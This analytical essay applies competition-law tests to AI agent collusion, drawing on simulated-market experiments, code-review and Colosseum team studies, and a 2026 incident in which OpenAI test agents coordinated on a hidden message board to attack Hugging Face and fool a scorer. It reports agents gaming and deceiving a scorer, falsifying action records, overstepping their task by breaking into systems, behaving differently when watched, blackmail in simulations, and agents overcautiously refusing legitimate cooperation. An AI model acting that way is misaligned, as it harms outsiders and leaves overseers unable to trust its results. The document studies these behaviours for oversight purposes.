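The European conditions therefore have to be restated as questions about how the convention works: whether outsiders can find out what it is, what happens to an agent that ignores it, and whether a newcomer can follow it without paying or asking permission. The committed-minority experiment also suggests a way to measure whether agents outside the majority can change a convention. But one party can also easily take over a convention that is easy to change, especially if that party can start a hundred new agents in a minute.

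An overseer can partly make up for the missing procedure by measuring how a convention affects agents that don't follow it, as long as it separates agents that don't know the convention from agents that are shut out by it. Even a harmless convention creates some difficulty for those who don't follow it. Suppose outside agents complete 90% of their tasks before a convention appears and 70% afterwards. If telling them about the convention raises the figure to 88%, most of the loss came from ignorance, and publishing the convention would remove it. If the figure stays at 70%, the convention shuts them out for some other reason and needs a fuller review.

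Some of the people the convention affects could never adopt it. For example, if agents learned to answer familiar agents first, patients who book by phone would wait longer. Teaching other agents the convention would not help these patients, so the overseer should measure their waits directly.

An overseer can also rerun the population several times and look for a less restrictive alternative among the conventions that emerge. If there is one, the overseer could instruct the agents to use it, or add agents that always follow it until the others switch.

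## Build the limits into the agents

*Compliance by design* builds legal limits into agents before they act, whereas an overseer who replaces a harmful convention corrects agents that already coordinate. A designer can put these limits in the agents' instructions, in their training objective, or in their environment, where software can monitor the agents and block or penalise some of their actions.

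Limits can be built into an agent's instructions, its training objective, or the software that monitors it, and each needs a different kind of rule. An agent must be able to apply an instruction using what it knows at the time. A training objective needs a rule that a program can score, because training involves too many episodes for people to judge. Monitoring software needs a measurable trigger and a fixed response.

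*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) writes rules for AI agents in a standard form that states whom each rule covers, what they must or must not do, what triggers the rule and what the consequence is. "Do not fix prices" fits this form easily, because agreeing a price with a competitor can be the trigger and a fine the consequence. "Do not restrain more than necessary" has no such trigger. To apply it, an agent would have to know what alternatives existed, how well each would have worked and whom it would have affected.

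A designer can sometimes make that comparison in advance and encode the answer. If the clinic's administrator decides that 40% of slots should stay open to everyone, the booking system can cap the rota at 60%. The agents then don't have to judge what is necessary. But the 40% figure suits only the current mix of patients, so the administrator would have to revise it as more patients got booking agents.

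### Two experiments with written prohibitions

Designers can't assume that agents will avoid price fixing without being told to. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded competing agents to coordinate prices. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The report describes a simulation and doesn't measure how often agents do this, but it raises the question of whether a sentence forbidding collusion would have helped.

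Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such a prohibition in a simulated market where two firms chose how much of each of two products to make. Each firm had a cost advantage in one product. In the competitive equilibrium, each would supply about 64% of the product it could make more cheaply, but the firms could earn more by dividing the market so that each left one product to the other.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, with pairs of agents based on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first condition, the agents had no rule. In the second, their prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. In the third, a program monitored output and market shares and imposed penalties. The researchers scored each run from 0, for no more specialisation or concentration than in the competitive equilibrium, to 4, for severe market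 division.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written prohibition barely changed how much the agents divided the market on average. Grok-4 Fast agents divided it less when told not to, but GPT-5 Mini agents divided it more. Each of these figures comes from only 15 runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

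The program that enforced the rules began with a warning. It then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could finally suspend the firm. Firms that stopped dividing the market could regain their good standing. The idea is to make collusion unprofitable even for an agent that cares only about profit. If $p$ is the chance that the program detects collusion and penalises it, $S$ the expected penalty and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding, deterrence requires

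$$pS \geq \Delta\pi.$$

If collusion brings in an extra $400 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $800.

The experiment does not prove that the fines caused the improvement, because the agents under enforced rules also received a notice every round that gave their status and advised them to "diversify across commodities". A further condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from clearer advice.

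The program also penalised firms on much the same measures that the researchers used to score the runs. Two firms could satisfy the program by each making some of both products while still keeping total output low. Average profits were 16% lower than in the condition without a rule, but the fines caused part of the drop, so it does not show how much customers gained.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, got a very different result from a written instruction. Their agents sold the same product, and each set a price in each of up to 1,000 periods. The agents saw their own sales and profits and usually their rival's past prices, but not the demand formula. The product cost $1 to make. The competitive equilibrium price was about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

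Two GPT-5-mini agents that valued future profits charged $2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price. When researchers told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average fell to $1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price and barely above cost.

### Why the results differ

A GPT-5 Mini model took part in both experiments and moved in opposite directions, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. The tasks may explain more of it. For an agent that sets one price, lowering it is an obvious way to look less collusive. A firm with two products has to work out how much specialisation is normal when one of them is cheaper for it to make. It was also prompted to settle on whichever allocation earned the most, and dividing the market earned more.

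The instructions also differed, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues listed three prohibited practices, while Keppo and colleagues gave a general instruction. Keppo and colleagues also had less evidence, because they ran each condition only five times. The obvious next experiment is to give the same model the same prohibition in both markets.

The instruction seems to have stopped the agents from doing their job, even if prices near cost look good for buyers. Under the demand formula in the experiment, a seller that charges $1.04 alongside its rival earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so a real shop with rent to pay might have closed. If the seller alone had raised its price to about $1.33, it would have earned more than three times as much. No competition law forbids a seller to make that decision independently.

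The instruction may not be the whole cause, because GPT-5-mini agents that considered only the current period charged $1.05 without it. The model may undercut too far whenever future profits don't count. Either way, a designer who checked only for high prices would have approved agents that competed badly.

The same mistake could do more harm outside a market. Booking agents that treated all coordination as suspect might stop telling one another which slots they had taken, and the double bookings would return. In the certification experiments, some agents told to avoid collusion made a different mistake and charged more than a monopolist would. Designers therefore have to test how an instruction changes agents' behavior, including behavior it was never meant to affect.

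### Mixing different agents

A designer or regulator might instead make collusion harder by mixing agents that differ. Keppo and colleagues tested this with versions of the open DeepSeek-R1 model, running each condition ten times.

| Agents in the market | Average price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two that value future profits | $1.80 | +22% |
| One that values them and one that ignores them | $1.62 | +10% |
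| Two with unequal access to data | $1.58 | +7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | +21% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program | $1.51 to $1.58 | +2% to +8% |
| Three that value future profits | $2.00 | +36% |
| Five that value future profits | $1.51 | +3% |

Differences in goals and information lowered prices much more than a difference in model size did. When a larger model met a smaller one, the larger tended to set a steady price and the smaller learned to follow it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairing models from different companies did not reliably reduce market division.

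The effect of unequal data fits the theory. Suppose a seller's rival notices a price cut with probability $\rho$. Using the profits from the earlier example with two sellers (50 each at the high price, 90 for undercutting and 10 under competition), high prices last only if each seller values next month's profit at no less than

$$\delta = \frac{90-50}{(90-50)+\rho(50-10)} = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

of the same profit today. If rivals notice every cut, 0.5 is enough. If they notice one in ten, the sellers need about 0.91, and the pact fails among sellers who value the future at 0.9.

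The table understates how far larger groups price above the competitive level, because it compares every market with the competitive price for two sellers. That price should fall as sellers are added. By the same demand formula, it would be about $1.37 with three sellers and $1.31 with five, so five sellers charging $1.51 are about 15% above it, not 3%. Adding agents seems to help once there are more than three, but it does not clearly restore competition.

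Variety also has a drawback. An agent that ignores the future is a poor partner in a cartel, but also in a research project that takes a year to produce results.

### When the cause is gone but the collusion continues

Agents may need different treatment once they have begun to collude. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's computer code. They were allowed to accept a partner's work only after reading its complete log. But the logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, and the agents could send only 200 characters in each of two rounds, so they could not accept any work without breaking the rule. They earned points for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it.

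Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted anyway. He saved each pair's history after its second collusion, then restarted the pair from that point with one thing changed. He did this with 15 histories for each of three models.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
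| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents' memories wiped and rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.*

The penalty may have been too small. It took away 10 points, and an agent earned 10 for correctly accepting good work, so an agent lost very little by accepting work that was almost certainly good. The penalty in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study could take a firm's entire profit for a round. The message made a large difference only to GPT-6-Luna, but that result suggests that agents should at least be told what a penalty is for.

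Replacing one agent also had limited success. When rewards stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent used a different model from its partner. Deleting only part of the agents' memories also usually failed.

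Making the rule possible to follow worked best. Once the agents could send complete logs, Cahyono planted faulty work, and the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The colluding agents had not become generally dishonest. In a smaller test, GPT-6-Luna agents that had accepted work without the log always admitted to an auditor that they had never received the log.

This looks more like employees ignoring a form that nobody could fill in than like a cartel. The results may not apply to agents that profit at an outsider's expense. Cahyono's attempts to test persistence in markets failed because new agents did not start out competing. On a different checking task, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that rewards had stopped nearly ended the collusion. But a designer should check that agents can do their work within a rule before penalising them for breaking it.

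### Agents that follow the law

Some legal scholars want to build agents that obey the law in general, so that designers do not have to list every prohibition. O'Keefe and co-authors proposed such agents in 2025 under the name *law-following AI*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that such an agent would refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the person it works for. The law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights, and agents in high-risk uses would have to pass a test before deployment.

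The main attraction of this approach is legitimacy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now write most of the principles that guide AI systems, while democratic laws come from public institutions that people can hold to account. The paper treats the law as a minimum standard that developers can add to. An agent could also follow the rules that would bind a person in its position, even if those rules don't legally apply to AI. The clinic's administrator could therefore borrow a rule from competition law even if that law does not cover a free clinic.

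Someone still has to decide which law the agent follows. Kolt and colleagues list as options the law where the agent operates, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. For a joint project, the choice can determine whether a restraint is allowed, since one that counts as ancillary in the United States may not in Europe.

The designer also has to choose whether an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent that follows only the wording will look for the nearest loophole, such as dividing customers when the rule mentions only prices. An agent that follows the purpose has to make the value judgements that law-following was supposed to avoid. This is especially hard in competition law because so much of it involves weighing effects. Since *Copperweld* exempts coordination within one company, an agent could also obey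 Section 1 while covering up another agent's mistakes.

Hernandez Delgado's more serious objection is that agents may obey only while they expect to be watched. She cites experiments in which 16 leading models worked in simulated companies. Each did something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive, in at least some runs, and explicit prohibitions only partly prevented this. In another study, 5 of 25 models handled harmful requests differently depending on whether the setting appeared to be a test or real use. An agent could likewise pass a legal test and break the law later.

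This objection is strong against relying on instructions or training alone. It matters less for a booking system that cannot give the rota more than 60% of its slots, because that limit holds whatever the agents expect. Penalties fall in between, because they can deter a purely self-interested agent, but only where it expects to be caught. Hernandez Delgado makes the similar point that the law encourages all people to obey but does not assume that they will.

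Training agents against the monitoring program might make their obedience more durable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for profit minus penalties, though they have not tested this. However, the agents might learn what the program fails to detect.

### A working order for designers

Designers should start with the cheapest measures and rely on each one only as far as the evidence allows.

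1. Put a few specific prohibitions in the instructions, next to examples of what remains allowed. Booking agents might be told not to reserve slots for one another's patients, but to announce every slot they take on a calendar everyone can read.
2. Limit the channels. Agents that only need to exchange free times do not need private messages, and an agent that cannot see its rivals' current plans has less to coordinate on. The designer should also check that the remaining channels can carry everything the rules require.
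3. Make agents log a reason before they adopt any restraint. The entry should name the task it serves, the alternatives they considered and the people it may affect.
4. Set penalties that exceed the likely gain after allowing for missed cases, and tell agents what they are for. Where a penalty only lowers a score that the agent does not pursue, the company that deployed it should pay.
5. Test the whole arrangement on legitimate cooperation as well as collusion.

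Agents cannot reliably apply the rule that a restraint be "no more than necessary". The best available substitute is to have them log their reason for each restraint in advance and let a reviewer judge it. An agent may give a false reason, so the reviewer should check important ones by rerunning the agents without the restraint. Logging reasons in advance at least stops the agents from inventing a better justification after someone complains.

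### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A test set should include opportunities to collude and opportunities to cooperate legitimately, and reviewers who did not design the agents should label them. Pairs of cases that differ in only one important fact are especially useful. For example, an agent might be able to warn another about forged payment confirmations in one case and about falling prices in the other. An agent that refuses to give either warning has probably learned to avoid warnings in general rather than to avoid collusion.

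The designer then calculates two error rates:

$$m = \frac{\text{harmful opportunities the agents took}}{\text{all harmful opportunities}}, \qquad f = \frac{\text{legitimate opportunities they refused}}{\text{all legitimate opportunities}}.$$

Hernandez Delgado's proposed test of legal compliance would similarly count refusals of lawful requests. Without $f$, an agent could get a perfect score by never cooperating.

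Suppose a designer tests agents, with and without the limits, on 100 opportunities for harmful cooperation and 100 for acceptable cooperation. The agents make the wrong choice on a share $m$ of the harmful opportunities and a share $f$ of the acceptable ones. If a share $h$ of the opportunities in real use is harmful, the agents will make $100[hm + (1-h)f]$ mistakes per 100 opportunities.

| | Without limits | With limits |
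|---|---|---|
| Harmful opportunities taken | 50 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Legitimate opportunities refused | 5 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Mistakes per 100 opportunities if 20 are harmful | 14 | 25.6 |
| Mistakes per 100 opportunities if 60 are harmful | 32 | 16.8 |

The limits reduce total mistakes only if more than about 37% of real opportunities are harmful. If each act of collusion does three times as much damage as a lost chance to cooperate, the limits are worthwhile when more than about 17% are harmful. A designer who reported only that collusion fell from 50% to 8% would leave out the figure needed to decide whether to use the limits.

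To check whether the agents behave well only when watched, the designer can mention monitoring in only half of the test cases. If 1 of the 8 acts of collusion occurs in the 50 cases that mention monitoring and 7 occur in the other 50, the rate in unwatched use may be closer to 14% than to 8%. Even agents that never collude in 100 tests could have a true rate of about 3%, or 30 acts of collusion a day if they met 1,000 opportunities daily.

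## Apply the tests to two recorded cases

The clinic's rota is invented, so nobody can dispute its facts. Two documented cases from 2026, both outside any market, are harder to judge. One is a set of experiments in which two AI agents could collude against their own team. The other is an attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on another company.

### Private channels inside a team

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to find out when some members of a team of language-model agents collude against the rest. They published it in February 2026 and later expanded it to 19 models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents work in three simulated workplaces. In the first, each agent represents a software engineer and may claim one task from a shared list. The team scores more for finishing many important tasks, and less when engineers take work that doesn't suit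 them or two agents claim the same task. In the second, agents schedule meetings, and in the third, they move patients and supplies around hospitals.

Normally the agents discuss their plans on a public channel before they act. The researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting they use it against anyone. In another version, they also told the pair to maximise their joint reward.

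Each agent $i$ is credited with a share $r_i$ of the team's score. Its *regret* is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action:

$$\delta_i = \max_{a}\, r_i(a, x_{-i}) - r_i(x),$$

where $x$ is what all the agents did and $x_{-i}$ is what everyone except $i$ did. The *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. Suppose A and B share a private channel, and C and D do not:

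| Agent | Best possible reward, given the others' actions | Actual reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The pair's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.5.

This figure does not show that A and B harmed anyone. Suppose that without the private channel they would have chosen less well, with regrets of 3 and 2, while C and D would have done the same. The advantage would then have been 0.5, so the channel would have raised it by 2 without making C or D worse off.

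The measure can also miss harm. If A and B take the only two easy tasks, and there is a heavy penalty for two agents claiming the same task, C's best remaining choice may be a hard task. If C takes that task, its regret is zero, even though it would have earned more if A or B had left it an easy one.

The researchers also measured the team's *overall regret*, or how far its total score fell short of the best possible. They had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

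| Compared with runs without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence, since 19 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time. With the channel alone, the coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The collusion rating clearly rose, but only by about half a point, and even a rating of 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job, suggests that its partner take a different one, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

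### Judging the pair

Under *Copperweld*, the engineers' agents would probably count as a single party, because they all work for one company. Asking whether anybody was relying on them to decide separately doesn't quite work here either, because the team wanted them to plan together. The team was relying on them not to favour one another at its expense. When agents are supposed to cooperate, an overseer should ask whether anybody was relying on them not to make this kind of side deal.

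An outright ban on dividing up tasks would not make sense, because the team needs to divide tasks to get its work done. A ban on joint deception would be more useful. In the meeting experiments, for example, the researchers had several agents repeat a false claim that a colleague was away all week. The ban would need to cover lies to other agents as well as lies to the people the agents work for.

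The pair that had a private channel but no instruction to maximise its own reward arguably had a joint project, avoiding duplicate work. That was part of the team's task, though the agents could have done it better on the public channel, where everybody would have known which jobs they had claimed. The pair told to maximise its own reward had no such project. Its instruction, like "get the best slots", did not specify a result, and nobody responsible for the rest of the team had approved it, so the pair could not defend its side deals as ancillary.

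In one test the pair was two of the six agents, a share above every antitrust safe harbour. But the hospital experiments suggest that a coalition's size matters less than the resources it controls. One agent in those experiments held supplies that it could move between hospitals. Coalitions that included this agent achieved their aims fairly reliably, while coalitions of departments alone often did not.

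The other agents count as outsiders to the pair's deals, but the potential losers are the company, if the team's total score falls, and the engineers, if they get heavier or less suitable tasks. An overseer should measure those losses directly and use the coalition advantage only as a clue to who gained.

With the channel alone, the evidence would not satisfy the first step of the rule of reason, which requires proof of harm. Nakamura and colleagues did find a larger effect when they ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times instead of 10. The advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they had picked this model because its effect looked large in the first ten runs, and they seem to have counted those ten among the 50. A fresh set of runs would be more convincing, but even then a higher advantage would not prove that anybody had lost.

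The evidence of harm is stronger in the hospital experiments where the researchers told coalitions what to aim for. Coalitions that controlled the supplies and were told to reduce the team's total reward raised the team's overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would satisfy the first step. Coalitions that controlled the supplies but sought reward for themselves usually gained an advantage but left overall regret at about its normal level, between 0.04 and 0.09. Whether that counts as harm depends on the welfare standard.

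The researchers also tested a less drastic remedy than closing the private channel. A monitor read the pair's messages and reported any private deals about tasks on the public channel. In 40 paired runs, this cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the researchers told the monitor to flag such deals whatever their effect on others, so it might also have flagged two agents that were merely avoiding duplicate work. They tried the monitor only on pairs told to collude, so they did not measure how much useful cooperation it would interrupt.

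It is also unclear how much secrecy contributed to any of these effects, because a private channel also gives two agents more chances to talk. Giving them a second public channel instead would help separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of those extra chances.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant each agent to work alone. But many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a way to leave one another messages.

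*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These attackers seem mainly to have hoped to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

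According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other company's service.

**Agreement.** The message board contains better evidence of agreement than most cartel cases do. Agents assigned one another work, reserved shared resources and vetoed one another's plans. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of completing its task. When it tried to delay, another agent wrote "please honor commit", and the first agent appears to have decided to go ahead.

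A court might still find no agreement under antitrust law, because OpenAI ran every agent. Some American courts make an exception for employees who conspire for a personal stake, but an agent trying to pass a test is very different from an employee with an interest in a competing business. Hugging Face would be much like Independence Tube in *Copperweld*, an outsider harmed by a single enterprise. The question about reliance fits this case much better, because OpenAI was relying on the agents to act separately. Its test was supposed to measure what each could do without the others.

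**Outright bans.** Both narrow bans suggested for AI agents would apply. The agents jointly tried to deceive OpenAI by making failures look like passes. Some also falsified records of their own actions, and the investigators found this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. People at OpenAI would have relied on the score, so it is a poor excuse that these seem to have been small trials aimed at the scorer rather than at people.

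**Joint project.** OpenAI had told each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. Many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the assigned task. Fooling the scorer was therefore the agents' own project, which nobody had approved. The attack was unnecessary even for that project, because the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers and OpenAI was not running that check.

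**Power.** The 700 attackers were only a few percent of the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. An overseer who counted agents would have cleared the coalition even under the European threshold for minor agreements. A screen for special access would have flagged the coalition, because its agents shared other people's credentials. Hugging Face also had no way to opt out.

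**Harm and benefit.** An investigator can show that a break-in harmed its victim without defining a market or comparing prices. A benefit that would offset the harm is hard to find. During the period the investigators studied, the agents found no general way to fool the scorer, and success would only have made OpenAI's test results less accurate. Reporting that the tasks were impossible would have been less harmful, but OpenAI would have had to allow such reports and not treat them as ordinary failures. In Europe, the coalition would fail the first condition for an exemption because it produced no gain in the assigned task.

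### What the cooperation test adds

The attack was wrong whether or not the agents cooperated. Most countries make unauthorised access to computers a crime, but the crime usually requires a person's intent, so a claim against OpenAI for carelessness might fit better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A court could consider this evidence without deciding whether the agents had made an agreement.

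A cooperation test adds a way to judge agents that never touched Hugging Face. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack. Those that helped plan how to fool the scorer were part of a harmful coalition, even if they never broke into anything. An agent that only asked for help with its task did much less.

Under the test, the message board also matters. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Once one agent had found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. If OpenAI had stopped only the first agent to break in, the others could have continued with what that agent had posted.

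The investigators could not rerun the agents without the board to see how much it had contributed, because about 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away.

OpenAI also held nearly all the evidence, and the burden of proof matters most in that situation. It gave the investigators access to its offices for six days and showed them transcripts that it said were unredacted. But it set the period they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

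A bigger weakness is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. They noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. A model from another company could have checked a sample of its work.

### Where careful judges could disagree

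In both cases, the tests needed substitutes for concepts that depend on a market.

| Market concept | Colosseum | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | Reliance on agents not to make side deals | Reliance on each agent to work alone |
| Market share | Control of hospital supplies | Access to credentials |
| Prices and output | Total score and engineers' workloads | Loss of control over systems and private code |
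| Consumers | The company and its engineers | Hugging Face and its users |

With these substitutes, the sequence gives a clear result for the attack and for sabotage in the simulated hospitals, but the other Colosseum experiments are more open to disagreement. A judge who adds up everyone's results could accept the hospital coalitions that sought reward for themselves, while one who protects each department could reject them on the same figures.

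The burden of proof could decide the case of the pair that had only a private channel. The interval for the pair's gain, −0.52 to 1.19, includes both zero and a gain of 1, so a challenger could not use it to show that the channel gave the pair an advantage, and the pair could not use it to show that it gained none. Putting the burden on the pair would be unreasonable here, since the researchers have the full record and can run more tests.

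Judges could also disagree about what the attackers intended. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet the investigators found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Both accounts can be true. Brandeis wrote in *Chicago Board of Trade* that good intentions do not save a harmful restraint, but that knowing the parties' intent can help a court interpret facts and predict effects. On that view, the agents' intentions might affect how an overseer responds, but they would not excuse the attack.

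The agents that used the board to look for the intended solutions to their tasks are harder to judge. The better argument is that their cooperation was harmful, because the test's purpose depended on agents working alone, and working together would lead OpenAI to overestimate what a single agent can do. Some might see it as ordinary teamwork, and the same conversation would be harmless in a workplace where nobody had asked for separate answers.

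### Signs that a judgement has gone wrong

Some mistakes are easier to notice in these records than in the abstract:

- *The reviewer has defined the project to fit the restraint.* If the agents' project was to learn how the scorer worked, breaking into Hugging Face can look like a reasonable step. If their project was the task that OpenAI assigned, it cannot. The reviewer should write down the project before looking at what the coalition did.
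- *The measure of harm covers only members.* A hospital coalition's low regret shows that its members did well. It doesn't show whether anybody else paid for that.
- *Messages count as proof of what agents did.* Nakamura and colleagues found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often chose actions that did not serve the plan. They also found models whose coalition advantage rose although their messages looked innocent.
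- *Nobody has tried the test on an innocent group.* A reviewer who picks two agents without a private channel and calculates their advantage will sometimes get a positive figure by chance. Without knowing how often that happens, the reviewer cannot tell what a positive figure means for a real coalition.
- *No result would change the verdict.* For the pair with only a private channel, a fresh set of runs in which the team's total score clearly fell should change it. If a reviewer cannot name a result like that, the evidence probably did not decide the case.
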